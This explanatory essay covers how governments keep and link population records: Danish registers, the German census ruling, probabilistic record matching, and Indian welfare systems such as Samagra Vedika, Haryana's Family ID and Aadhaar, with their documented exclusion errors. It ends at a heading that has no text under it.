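# How governments' records on their populations shape government AI and state power

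## What governments know about their populations, and why nobody else does

Every modern government keeps records of who lives in its territory, where they live, what they earn, what they own and what public benefits they receive. Most of this is administrative data, which officials collect while running services and enforcing the law. Many countries also maintain a population register, an official list of everyone who lives there, usually with their address, birth date and family links. For a long time these records were kept on paper in separate offices, and clerks needed months to combine them. Computers removed much of that labour, and artificial intelligence (AI) is removing more. Some people expect this to help governments run better, for example by paying benefits without an application form and catching fraud early. Others expect it to make governments harder for citizens to resist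 or remove.

Governments everywhere collect much the same kinds of information about their populations but organise it differently. India gives residents one identity number, Aadhaar, for use across services. Estonia keeps its databases separate but lets them query each other through shared software called X-Road. Chinese authorities have pooled records in pilots of what they call social credit.

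### One person's file

Denmark offers the clearest view of a full set of government records, because Danish medical researchers constantly use the registers and describe them in their papers. Anna Holm, an invented example, is a 46-year-old nurse who lives in Odense.

Denmark's Civil Registration System, founded in 1968, holds Anna's name, sex, date and place of birth, citizenship, address and marital status. It also links her to her parents, siblings and spouse, and gives her a number that no one else will ever receive, according to the ageing study *Physical robustness and resilience among long-lived female siblings*. Researchers can use the same number to link other registers, which cover incomes from tax assessments since 1970, births since 1973, hospital contacts since 1977, prescriptions since 1995, and the highest level of schooling each person completed, according to *Cohort profile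 and representativeness of participants in the Danish monozygotic twin study* (Olofsson, Olesen and colleagues, 2025). Officials could therefore look up what Anna's mother earned in the year before Anna was born, and every prescription Anna has filled since she was about fifteen.

Most of what a tax office knows comes from someone other than the taxpayer. In the United States, employers report wages and banks report interest to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The National Taxpayers Union, which regards this reporting as a burden, also lists dividends, mortgage interest, student loans, tuition and some gambling winnings in *The Growth of Third-Party Tax Reporting to the Internal Revenue Service*. The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) counts 4.2 billion electronic reports of this kind in one fiscal year, plus 272.5 million others, compared with 162.8 million individual tax returns. That is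 about 27 reports per return, though some of the reports concern businesses.

Benefit files contain more intimate details. Suppose Anna separates from her husband and claims help with the rent. The agency now learns who lives with her, how much she has in savings and perhaps why she cut her working hours. Property records show any flat she owns, what she paid and who lent her the money, and the vehicle register links a number plate to her name and address. Each entry reveals little alone, but a change of address, a fall in income and a new prescription in the same month can together reveal things about her life that she may not have told her sister.

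### Where the exclusivity comes from

One reason governments know more about their populations than anyone else is that they can compel people to report information. Danish residents must report a new address within five days or lose their state benefits, according to the medical study *Mortality among Patients with Cleared Hepatitis C Virus Infection*. Voluntary surveys can miss many people. Olofsson's team invited 9,036 twins, all of them already in a research registry, to fill in a questionnaire on migraine, and 43% did so. Those who didn't reply had less schooling and lower incomes (a median of 360,000 kroner a year, against 400,000), which the researchers know because the state's registers already covered them.

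Governments can require people to register, so their records cover more of the population than any voluntary service's. By 2005 the Danish system held records on 8.2 million people, of whom 5.4 million were alive and living in the country. The rest had died or left, but the system kept their records. A single number, called a unique identifier, links each person's records across offices and decades. Where a country lacks one, officials must guess which records belong to the same person.

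A less obvious advantage is that governments often learn whether a suspicion was right. An advertiser who guesses that a customer is pregnant may never find out, but a tax inspector who audits a return gets an answer. Training a predictive model takes thousands of such answers. By the IRS's figures, inspectors had closed 498,386 audits of individual returns for the 2021 tax year, and 65,979 of them, about 13%, ended with no change. The serious flaw in these outcomes is that they exist only for returns that somebody chose to audit. About 45% of those audits were of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, though they filed only a fifth of all returns. Taxpayers who never answer the agency's letter can also lose by default, and these cases are recorded as errors found.

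Finally, the law limits who else can use these records. US law makes tax returns confidential, and officials who leak them can go to prison. Danish researchers may analyse the registers on the servers of Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, but cannot copy individual records out, as the pollution study *Health Effects of PCBs in Residences and Schools (HESPERUS)* describes.

Governments sometimes waive this protection. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Britain's National Health Service, from late 2015, gave the AI company DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients for a kidney-diagnosis app. Both failed to follow the safeguards in force, and oversight bodies imposed sanctions once the deal came to light. In 2021 Nigeria gave its social protection database to a contractor identifying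 poor city residents to receive pandemic cash payments. The monopoly therefore rests on policy, and a government can share its records with anyone it chooses, within the limits its courts and regulators enforce.

### What companies know better

Commercial data is richer than government records in some respects. A phone platform can know where Anna's phone was overnight, what she searched for and whom she messages. Her bank sees each card payment within seconds. A tax office's records on her may be a year old, and they contain nothing about her tastes or moods. The companies probably have better data for predicting what she will buy next week, and perhaps how she will vote.

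Companies know less about people who don't use their services. A bank has records only on its own customers, and a platform has only accounts, some of them fake, whose owners can leave. Data brokers, which buy and resell personal information, come closest to covering the whole population, as governments aim to, but the quality of their data is poor. *Measuring Biases in a Data Brokers Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski, 2022) used names from North Carolina's voter records to test what further details the broker Experian could supply. People in poorer areas were less likely to appear in Experian's files, and the details of those who did were more likely to be wrong. Welfare records, by contrast, hold more information on poorer people. Nico Neumann, who has tested brokers' consumer profiles in several studies, told the news site The Record that audiences built from web-tracking data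 were sometimes barely better than chance, and that quality in 2024 was no higher than eight years before.

Broker data also doesn't stay exclusive, because brokers sell to almost anyone and hackers steal from them. Staff of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) estimate that recent broker breaches cost consumers more than $20 billion. A government can buy commercial data and add it to its own, but no broker can lawfully buy a nation's tax returns.

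### Three kinds of government AI

People use "AI" for very different pieces of government software, and what can go wrong depends on which one an office is running.

The oldest kind of system matches records and applies written rules. If an employer reports wages of $52,000 and the worker declares $45,000, the software flags the gap and sends a letter. It doesn't learn from data, and many engineers would not call it AI. The IRS's Automated Underreporter Program works this way. It closed 987,460 cases in fiscal 2025 and added about $5.9 billion in assessments, according to the accounting firm The Fino Partners. Matching records can also help people. Italy's data platform lets public bodies pre-fill forms and check eligibility for benefits using records that other offices hold, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026). When this kind of system makes a mistake, somebody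 can usually trace it to a wrong record, a wrong match or a bad rule.

Results from predictive models are harder to contest. Developers take past cases with known outcomes, use software to find which recorded traits were associated with each outcome, and apply the resulting formula to new people. The output is often a risk score, a number used to rank people by how likely they are, for example, to have made an incorrect claim. Even a good model flags some people wrongly (false positives), and when one of them asks why, there may be no single mismatched record to point to.

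Language models are the newest kind of automated system. Developers train them on vast amounts of text, and they answer questions in ordinary prose. A language model with access to databases and permission to act unprompted becomes an agent that can look up a claim, draft a decision and send it. It can work through caseworkers' notes and letters, which rule-based systems and most scoring systems did not use. Because it can do clerical work, an office could examine far more files than its staff could open. Language models can also write fluent but false statements about real people.

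Governments seldom make clear which kind of AI they mean. The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, credits "artificial intelligence and advanced analytics" with finding fraud more accurately, which could describe all three. Estonia's former chief data officer argues in *AI Won't Transform Government Without Governable Data* (Tony Blair Institute, 2026) that some problems call for a language model, others for rule-based automation, and others only for cleaner data or a change in the law. Consistent with this, the OECD found in 2025 that most public-sector AI was still in exploration or pilots, and that systems spread most easily where records were already orderly, as in tax. Many governments have yet to connect their records. Of 36 OECD countries, 30 have a system for exchanging data between offices, but more than half of central government institutions use it in only 23.

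### Legibility

The most influential account of why states want such records is *Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James C. Scott (1998). Scott described a premodern state that knew little about its subjects' wealth, land or even identity, so its taxes and levies were crude. He used the word legibility for how far officials can see and classify a population through standard records, and treated much of modern government as a long effort to increase it.

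Surnames are his best example. Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no fixed family name, which worked well enough among neighbours but confused tax collectors. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Claveria, sent out a catalogue of surnames for local officials to assign. Each town received a few pages of the alphabetical list, so whole towns had names that began with the same letter. Claveria ordered teachers to stop pupils using any other name and officials to refuse documents without the new ones. He expected a register costing 20,000 pesos to bring in at least 100,000 a year. The episode also shows that records can change what they describe, since most Filipinos eventually bore names from the list.

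Scott saw that governments could use the same knowledge to help or harm people. He credited American disease surveillance, built on reports from a sample of hospitals, with the discovery of AIDS and Legionnaires' disease. He also reproduced a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jews. The office compiled it from a compulsory registration of Jews and the city's population and business registers. The map guided the round-ups, and the occupiers eventually deported 65,000 people. Scott wrote that officials could, in principle, have used the same information to feed them.

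Readers have since drawn two conclusions from this. Some argue that a state that can see its population can provide for it. *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), by the economist Brad DeLong, supports this view with the example of the sixth-century emperor Justinian, who could not see what happened on the great estates in his empire. Landlords hired away his soldiers as private enforcers, and a tenant in debt could beg only the landlord for mercy, so being invisible to the emperor did not make the tenant free. Others argue that a state that can see its population can also control it. DeLong granted that officials with a clear view of society can turn on it or simply blunder. He added that states have done poorly at restraining their own functionaries whether or not they could see their populations clearly, and in Justinian's case the landlord was also head of the imperial bureaucracy.

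Evidence on both responses is thin. *No taxation without informational foundation*, which combines cross-country statistics with histories of Argentina and Chile, finds that states with accurate information raise more revenue. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), however, finds that France's land survey under Napoleon did not raise national revenue and that its benefits were local. Garbe, McMurry and colleagues (2025) studied the people being recorded. In *Who Wants to be Legible?*, they asked 2,072 Kenyans to judge hypothetical digital identity schemes whose features the researchers varied. Support was broad, apparently because respondents wanted access to services. There were also hints that features that make surveillance easier might discourage people from taking part in opposition politics.

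### Purpose limitation and the German census

That last worry shaped one of the most important legal limits on government records. West Germany planned a full census for 1983, with fines for anyone who refused to answer. The questions covered work, schooling, housing, commuting and religious membership. The law also let municipalities correct their resident registers with the answers, and let statisticians pass individual records, without names, to ministries and other public bodies. Thirty people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*.

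The judges accepted that a modern state needs statistics and upheld the questions, but they objected to where the answers would go. Computers can store a fact forever and combine it with any other, so no item of data is insignificant, and its risk depends on what officials may link it to. People who cannot tell who knows what about them will become cautious, and may stay away from a protest if they think the authorities are keeping a list. The judges thought this harmed democracy as well as the individual. They derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of dignity and personality. Under this right, people in principle decide for themselves whether to disclose their data and how it is used.

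The state may override this right for a pressing public interest, through a clear and proportionate statute with built-in safeguards. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a statute covering records that identify people must also name their purposes in advance, and officials may not stockpile the data for undecided purposes or pass it to another agency for a different use. The rules for statistics are looser because nobody can foresee every use of a census, but officials must keep the answers confidential and remove identities as soon as they can. The court voided the clauses on resident registers and ministries because they did not meet these requirements. The judges also warned that a uniform personal identifier, of the kind Denmark had given its residents fifteen years earlier, would make it possible to assemble full profiles of citizens.

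Purpose limitation is older than the court's judgment. West Germany's data protection statute already forbade staff to use personal data outside its designated purpose, and Garnett, in *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality*, traces that body of law to an act of the state of Hesse in 1970. After the judgment, an ordinary parliamentary majority could no longer abolish the principle. The lawyer Thomas Helbing, in a note on the judgment, describes it as a regular benchmark under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Czech judges drew on it when they annulled their country's data retention rules in 2011, according to the German data protection officers' association BvD (2023). The opposite of purpose limitation is function creep, the gradual use of a system for things that nobody set it up to do.

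### Three questions about power

People arguing about records and "state power" often mix up three questions, each with an answer that outsiders can check. The first is what the state can do, meaning how quickly officials can find everyone with a given trait, how many staff that takes, and what the officials can then pay, stop or seize. The second is whom the state does this for. One test is whether an office that matches records to find overpayments also uses them to find people who never claimed what they were due. The third is who can stop the state, which depends on whether the person affected hears of the decision, whether a court or parliament can obtain the reasons, and whether officials obey an order to halt. Accountability is the ability of people, courts and parliaments to learn what a state did, demand reasons and have it corrected. Entrenchment is the process by which a government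 or official body becomes harder to remove or restrain.

States that are equally able to find people can differ greatly in how they use that ability and whether courts limit it. Amsterdam's register in 1941 and West Germany's in 1983 both let officials find almost anyone. An occupying power used Amsterdam's for murder, and no court stopped it. In West Germany, thirty people brought complaints, and eight judges struck out the offending clauses before officials had collected any forms.

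## How separate records are matched to one person

With a uniform personal identifier of the kind that worried the German judges, joining records is a database lookup. The software checks whether the numbers in two files match, so it doesn't have to estimate whether the records belong to the same person.

Lookups by number can still go wrong if a clerk types someone else's number or an office issues two numbers to one person. Many identifiers include a check digit, calculated from the other digits, which lets software reject most typing errors. It can't detect a valid number entered for the wrong person, as when a registrar records a death under the number of the dead man's son.

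Many records have no shared number, because each office began its own list or because a court has restricted the number's use. Officials must then decide from a name, an address and perhaps a birth date whether two entries describe the same person. Entity resolution software estimates whether they do, usually with a statistical model. Its mistakes are hard to spot because a file that wrongly combines two people looks much like any other.

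### From scattered records to a profile

Amnesty International published a technical guide to matching records after studying a system in India. It gives the example of a name that appears as "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one database and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another. An exact comparison treats these as two people.

Entity resolution software first cleans the records by putting dates into one format, removing titles and punctuation, and splitting names into parts. It then has to limit the number of comparisons. Comparing every record in one list of 30 million with every record in another of the same size would mean 900 trillion pairs, which would take 28 years at a million pairs a second. Engineers therefore sort the records into blocks, such as people with the same birth year and district, and the software compares only records within a block. If one office has the wrong birth year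 for somebody, that person's two records land in different blocks and are never compared, so engineers often repeat the process with different blocks.

Within each block, the software compares pairs of records field by field. It can record whether two fields agree or measure how similar they are, so that "Murali" and "Muralee" count as nearly the same. It combines the results into one score per pair and treats pairs that score above a chosen threshold as matches. Finally, it clusters the matched pairs into profiles. If record A matches B, and B matches C, the software may put all three into one profile even though A and C look nothing alike, so one wrong match can merge two people's entire files.

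### The arithmetic of a match

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two Canadian government statisticians, published the classic scoring method in 1969. It needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. m is below 1 because people move house and clerks misspell names. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people.

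A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the score, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. The software adds the sum to the prior log-odds, which express how likely a match was before any comparison. The score is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds of a match.

In a hypothetical case, an official searches a database of 30 million people for a benefit claimant and finds a record with the same surname and birth year but a different address.

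| Evidence | m | u | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, 1 in 30 million | | | −24.8 |
| Surname agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 |
| Birth year agrees | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.6 |
| Address disagrees | 0.8 | 0.001 | −2.3 |
| Total | | | about −15 |

A total of −15 bits means odds of roughly 1 in 35,000 that the two records belong to the same person, so a match that looks close is almost surely wrong. One person in a hundred, or 300,000 people, shares the claimant's surname by chance, and one in fifty of those, or 6,000, also shares the birth year. Nearly all of them live at a different address from the claimant, and the record the official is looking at almost certainly belongs to one of them.

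Comparing more fields can make the search succeed. If the address had agreed, it would have added 9.6 bits and raised the probability of a match to about 10%. If the father's name had agreed too (with m at 0.85 and u at 0.002), the probability would have risen to about 98%.

That 98% is too high for some people, because adding up the bits assumes that the fields are independent. Two brothers in one house share a surname, an address and a father's name, so the software counts nearly the same fact three times. Agreement on a common surname is also weaker evidence. If a tenth of the population has the same surname, agreement on it adds about 3 bits, not 6.5. A system that uses one average value of u for every surname will therefore make more false matches among people with common names, who may belong disproportionately to particular communities.

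Someone must also choose the threshold for a match. A low threshold links people to strangers' records, while a high one misses genuine links. When officials use the links to look for ineligible claimants, a false link can cost someone a benefit, and a missed one can let an ineligible car owner keep collecting it. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, argues that governments lean towards catching more claimants because they must justify the cost of the software with savings. His argument is based on incentives, and Amnesty doesn't know where any Indian state set its threshold.

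### A rickshaw puller and a car owner

Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, uses entity resolution to check who is eligible for welfare. Its system, Samagra Vedika, comes from Posidex Technologies. The Hyderabad police adopted it first, in 2016, to profile people of interest. Officials tried it for subsidised food the same year and had extended it to most state welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera.

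The system joins as many as 30 databases. Amnesty examined a state presentation to the World Bank, which suggests that the system matches people on name, address, birth date, phone number and father's name. It does not need Aadhaar, India's national identity number. In October 2018, three weeks after the Supreme Court restricted the uses of Aadhaar, Telangana's IT secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, offered the system to the central government. HuffPost India's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020) reproduces part of his email, which promised record linkage "without depending on any unique ID". The court's limits on Aadhaar had left officials free to join records by this less exact method.

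Another official, G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, told HuffPost India that the state did not need anyone's consent because it only combined data that departments already held. The German court had restricted this kind of reuse, and Smitha Krishna Prasad, a legal researcher in Delhi, argued that India's privacy ruling did too.

A HuffPost India reporter watched an official type in the names of a famous athlete and the athlete's father. Within seconds the screen showed 12 linked records, including ones for school exams and vehicles. The software then identified a sibling. The official said the athlete had never declared this sibling to any government office, and that only very senior law enforcement officials could use the family network feature.

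For food subsidies, a written rule decides who is eligible after the model has linked the records. A family qualifies if it earns less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a town, unless it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a shop, or a member has a regular job. The rule is easy to understand, but it rejects an eligible family if the model links them to somebody else's car.

The matching system linked Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, to a car belonging to Syed Hyder Ali. His wife, Bismillah Bee, had lost the family's food card in 2016, and officials took until 2021 to reject her application for a new one, citing the car. Her husband died of cancer that year. The old card had entitled the couple to up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, about a fortieth of the market price. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, Bee traced the car's registration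 number to its real owner. Officials accepted her evidence but refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which reporters found was untrue.

Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the software, but not to agree with it. In *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, officials across several states told The Reporters' Collective that they simply rejected anyone the algorithm marked as rich because, they said, people lie about their wealth.

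### What the 7.5% measures

Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards without notifying the families. SQ Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, sued. The state's High Court dismissed the case, but in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022) India's Supreme Court ordered officials to make field checks of every card cancelled under the central government's 2016 directives, about 1.9 million in all. Families filed 491,899 applications for re-verification. By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%.

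The number of cards the state wrongly cancelled cannot be reliably estimated by multiplying 1.9 million by 7.5%, which gives about 143,000. The applicants were a self-selected quarter of those who had lost cards. Families who knew they were ineligible may not have bothered to apply, which would make the rate too high for the whole group. But some of the poorest may never have heard of the process, or may have moved away or died, which would make it too low. Officials had also processed fewer than half of the applications, and not necessarily in random order.

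The approvals don't cleanly measure past mistakes either. A family that earned too much in 2016 might have qualified by 2022, or the other way around. The officials who checked could also be wrong, as they were about Bee's income.

The 7.5% figure is not the matching software's error rate either. Samagra Vedika was introduced only in 2016, after some of the cancellations, and the state told the court that it had weighed 17 parameters, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. The firm finding is that officials re-examined the cases of 15,471 families without cards and decided that they should have them. If the remaining applications had succeeded at the same rate, the total would have been about 37,000.

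### The state's defence

Ranjan told Al Jazeera that the older system of home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika replaced it with a transparent method. Rao argued that people with cars, land or businesses were collecting pensions and cheap food while others who qualified went without.

State auditors found evidence that ineligible people were receiving pensions. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit of Direct Benefit Transfer Scheme ‘Aasara Pensions in Telangana’* (2023) covers the state's pensions for old, widowed and disabled people, which run on separate software. Auditors compared the pension rolls with vehicle records and concluded that car owners had received about 520 million rupees. That figure may reflect false links because it came from record matching. But in a small survey, 32 of 480 pensioners, about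 7%, were ineligible by their own account, a finding that involved no software.

The largest sum in the audit was 11.75 billion rupees, about 5% of the scheme's spending over three years. It went to 202,000 people whom the department had already identified for exclusion, so better matching would not have prevented these payments.

The auditors also showed that the pension files held little data that software could use. In *Evaluation of Controls in Aasara IT Application*, a chapter of the same audit, they reported that 4.6 million of 5 million beneficiaries had no recorded birth date. Officials had told the contractor to fill in missing ages, and the contractor changed the ages of 388,005 old-age pensioners without supporting documents. Anyone who later matched these records by age would have been comparing invented numbers. Pensioners and staff had logged 53,097 problems in the system, 97%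 of them requests to change someone from ineligible back to eligible. The auditors took this to mean that officials had removed people erratically or on false information.

Ranjan said in 2019 that he could assemble anyone's digital footprint with about 96% accuracy. If that means one resident in 25 has a faulty profile, 1.2 million people are affected. The state has also said that the software "never misses the right match" and produces the fewest false positives. These aims conflict, because lowering the matching threshold to catch every true match also lets in more false ones. The state says its departments checked samples and found very high accuracy, but it has published no data that would let anyone else repeat the checks.

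### An audit that never ran

Journalists asked for Samagra Vedika's source code and data formats under India's Right to Information Act. The IT department refused, saying that the company had rights over them. The act lets officials release commercial secrets when the public interest is strong enough, but Amnesty notes that they did not consider whether it was. Tapasya, a reporter who had asked repeatedly, eventually got a demonstration, but it was a fast slide show that she could not record or copy.

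In 2023, Amnesty also tried to test EntityMatch, the general-purpose matching product from Posidex that underlies Samagra Vedika. Amnesty's researchers planned to send it invented welfare records, including a known number of true duplicates, and see which ones it matched. They could then have measured its accuracy and checked whether it treated some groups worse than others, perhaps including people with common names. They learned how to structure the fake records from documents that other researchers had obtained.

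Amnesty could not complete its test of the software because access cost too much. After a year of work it had a test design but no results, so it has not shown that the software is biased or how often it is wrong. Even a completed test would have covered the general product, not the settings that Telangana chose.

### The living dead of Haryana

Haryana, a state in northern India, built a database called Parivar Pehchan Patra, or Family ID, which gives each family a number and links its members to several government databases. From June 2020 the state used it to decide who qualified for benefits, including a pension of 2,750 rupees a month for people over 60 on low incomes. The database listed Dhuli Chand, aged 102, as dead, and his pension stopped, according to the Pulitzer Center. Six months later, in September 2022, he staged his own wedding procession with a placard that read "your uncle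 is alive".

The Reporters' Collective found that Haryana declared more than 300,000 people dead in three years, thousands of them wrongly. The state's chief minister reportedly admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed through the Family ID, about 70%, were eligible. That figure appears to cover all removals, including those based on false income data, so it does not show how often the database wrongly recorded a death.

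Reporters described the system as artificial intelligence, but some of its errors could have happened without a model. Navin Kumar was listed as dead because a registrar had issued his father's death certificate in his name, according to *One ID Many Benefits*, a magazine article on the Magzter platform. Even a perfect match would have copied that mistake into the database, because an identifier helps officials find the right file but can't correct what is in it. In another case, described in The Tribune's *Pension predicament*, a man whose wife had died was himself recorded as dead, and an official blamed outdated Aadhaar details.

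Haryana's government had promoted the scheme as the solution to such mistakes. But once the database existed, a wrong certificate that might previously have sat harmlessly in one office could stop a pension.

### New cards in Telangana

In November 2023, Telangana's High Court found that two of the women who had sued over food cards were eligible, but they had to wait for the state to issue new cards. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024, more than seven years after losing hers. By then a new government was inviting applications, and it used the same technology to screen them, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

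The food rolls have since grown. In July 2025 the state began handing out 560,000 new cards, bringing the total to 9.56 million households, according to The South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025). A year later there were 10.54 million cards covering 34 million people, and the state was requiring holders to complete an electronic identity check, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). A state that screens claimants with software can therefore still expand its rolls if ministers want to. The totals do not separate families who had wrongly lost a card from new households.

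In May 2026 Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered a "Unified Card" for every citizen. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Moots AI-Based Unified Card For Citizens In Telangana*, the plan includes a new survey of every family, profiling with AI, and possibly a state identity number. Reddy also wants death certificates to reach the pension database automatically. The public broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create “one stop multi purpose Unified Card”* (2026), said the system would eliminate "human interface" in delivering welfare. Reddy presented this as a way to get benefits to the right people, and fewer officials would mean fewer chances to demand a bribe. But it could also remove the official to whom someone wrongly recorded as dead, like Dhuli Chand, could show that he was alive.

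A state number would let officials replace many of Samagra Vedika's estimates with lookups. But someone must first attach the new number to old records that lack it, which again requires entity resolution. If Syed Hyder Ali's car is linked to the wrong number at that stage, every later lookup will return it as an exact match.

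## India Stack: one identity number and the services built on it

Telangana's software had to estimate which records belonged together. Two offices that have both recorded a person's Aadhaar number can match their records without estimating. Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that India's central government has issued to more than 1.3 billion people. India Stack is the name for Aadhaar and the payment, document and data-sharing services built around it. Its advocates promote it abroad as digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which public and private services can run.

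Aadhaar's central database holds fairly little about each person, though people often imagine it as one enormous file on every Indian. Different bodies run the other layers of India Stack.

| Layer | What it does | Who runs it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | Confirms that people are who they claim to be | Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a government body | Name, birth date, sex, address, photograph, ten fingerprints, two iris scans, sometimes a phone number and email |
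| UPI | Moves money between bank accounts by phone | National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company that banks own | Payment records, while balances stay with the banks |
| DigiLocker | Fetches official documents such as driving licences | The IT ministry | Links to documents that the issuing offices keep, plus users' own uploads |
| Account Aggregator | Passes financial data between institutions when the customer consents | Private companies with a central bank licence | Records of consent, but not the financial data, which passes through encrypted |

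The Aadhaar Act of 2016 bars UIDAI from collecting anyone's caste, religion, income or medical history. The tax department keeps tax returns, and the states keep ration lists. But these offices record Aadhaar numbers in their files, so anyone with access to two of the files can join them with a database lookup.

### One widow's rice and pension

Sunita Devi, an invented example, is a 66-year-old widow in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. She is entitled to subsidised rice and a small monthly pension.

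A resident enrols in Aadhaar once. An operator types in their details, photographs them, and scans their fingertips and irises. Software run by the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) then compares the scans with those of everyone already enrolled, to stop one person from getting two numbers. This step uses a statistical model because no two scans of the same finger are identical. If the software finds no match, UIDAI issues a number.

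An Aadhaar number is of no use to a resident until clerks link it to other lists. The state food department enters it beside the resident's name on the ration list, the pension office does the same on its own list, and the bank attaches it to the resident's account. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) keeps a directory of which bank each Aadhaar number is linked to. If the pension office enters someone else's number, the money goes to that person and no step in the process shows an error.

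At the ration shop, Sunita puts her finger on the dealer's machine, which encrypts the scan and sends it with her number to UIDAI. UIDAI's software compares the scan only with those stored under that number and returns a yes or a no. A fuller check, which banks use to open accounts, also returns the person's name, address and photograph. The dealer hands over the rice, and the machine records the sale with the food department. UIDAI logs which organisation asked and when, but the act forbids it to record why.

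The yes or no comes from comparing a similarity score with a threshold, as in record matching. The fingerprint check can fail because years of farm work wear fingerprints down and the machine usually needs a phone signal. Sunita may be able to use an iris or face scan instead if the dealer has the equipment, or a code sent to her phone if she has one.

Sunita does not need to give a fingerprint for her pension to reach her bank account. The pension office sends out a list of Aadhaar numbers and amounts, NPCI looks up the bank for each number, and the bank credits the account. She gives her fingerprint again if she withdraws the cash from a village banking agent. She would use UPI only to pay a shopkeeper by phone.

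By the end of the month, the food department has a record of the rice, the bank has her balance, and UIDAI has only a record that certain organisations checked her identity. Defenders of Aadhaar say that no single office holds all her records. Critics reply that the shared number makes it easy for a government to combine them.

### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

Identity checks cost money and sometimes wrongly turn people away. Three economists tested whether the checks are worth it by working with two state governments that introduced them in random order.

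*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied a fingerprint smartcard that the southern state of Andhra Pradesh issued under its own scheme, separate from Aadhaar. The state used the cards to pay pensions and wages from a public-works programme. Among 157 subdistricts with 19 million people, a lottery chose 112 to receive the cards first, while the other 45 waited. The sample was 8,000 households in eight districts, according to *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. The study measured leakage, which is mostly theft, by comparing what households said they had received with what the state had recorded paying them.

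In subdistricts still waiting for the cards, about 31% of recorded wages never reached workers. The cards cut this share to about 18%, and roughly halved pension leakage from an already low 6%. Workers' earnings from the programme rose by about a quarter, though the state spent no more. Workers were also paid sooner and spent less time collecting their wages. Muralidharan and colleagues calculated that the time saved was worth as much as the whole system cost.

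The checks don't seem to have shut people out. In the subdistricts with cards, a larger share of households found work on the programme, and recipients overwhelmingly preferred the new system. One likely reason is that the rollout was incomplete. After two years, only about half of payments in those subdistricts went through the cards, because the state let people without one keep collecting their money the old way.

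### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

In late 2016, Jharkhand moved its distribution of subsidised food to a "paperless" system that authenticated people by their Aadhaar numbers, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. The site's reporter could easily see the problems in Latehar district but asked where the benefits were.

The same economists ran the trial there and published it as *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025). It covered about 15 million people in 132 subdistricts, 87 of which started the checks first. On average, the checks alone did not reduce leakage, and they slightly raised recipients' cost of collecting food. The 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand suffered most, and the value of the food they received fell by about 10%.

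The result makes sense given how dealers steal. A fingerprint shows who is standing at the counter, but not how much rice is in the bag. A dealer can scan a customer's fingerprint, record 35 kilograms and hand over 30.

Theft fell only when the state began to use the machines' data. From July 2017 officials calculated how much grain each dealer should still have in stock and sent that much less. Many dealers had already sold that grain, so they passed part of the shortage on to customers. The value of the grain the state sent out fell by 18% in subdistricts that had just received the machines and by 36% in those that had used them for longer, where the gap between recorded and actual stocks had grown larger. Recipients bore between a fifth and a third of the cuts, and the rest reduced leakage. These estimates are less reliable than the first set because the policy began everywhere at once,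 leaving no comparison group. The state abandoned the policy after a few months.

Muralidharan and colleagues concluded that corruption fell but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. Economists call it exclusion error when an entitled person is refused a benefit or loses it.

The interpretation is still in dispute. Drèze et al. called the economists' summary misleading in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply on the website Ideas for India. They argued that the brief episode with the dealers' stocks barely changes a diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues defended their reading. The randomised part of the trial supports the critics on the fingerprint check itself, which imposed costs and saved nothing. The later months show that sales data can reduce theft, but the state could perhaps have collected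 it without refusing food to anyone whose fingerprint failed.

### Why the two trials came out differently

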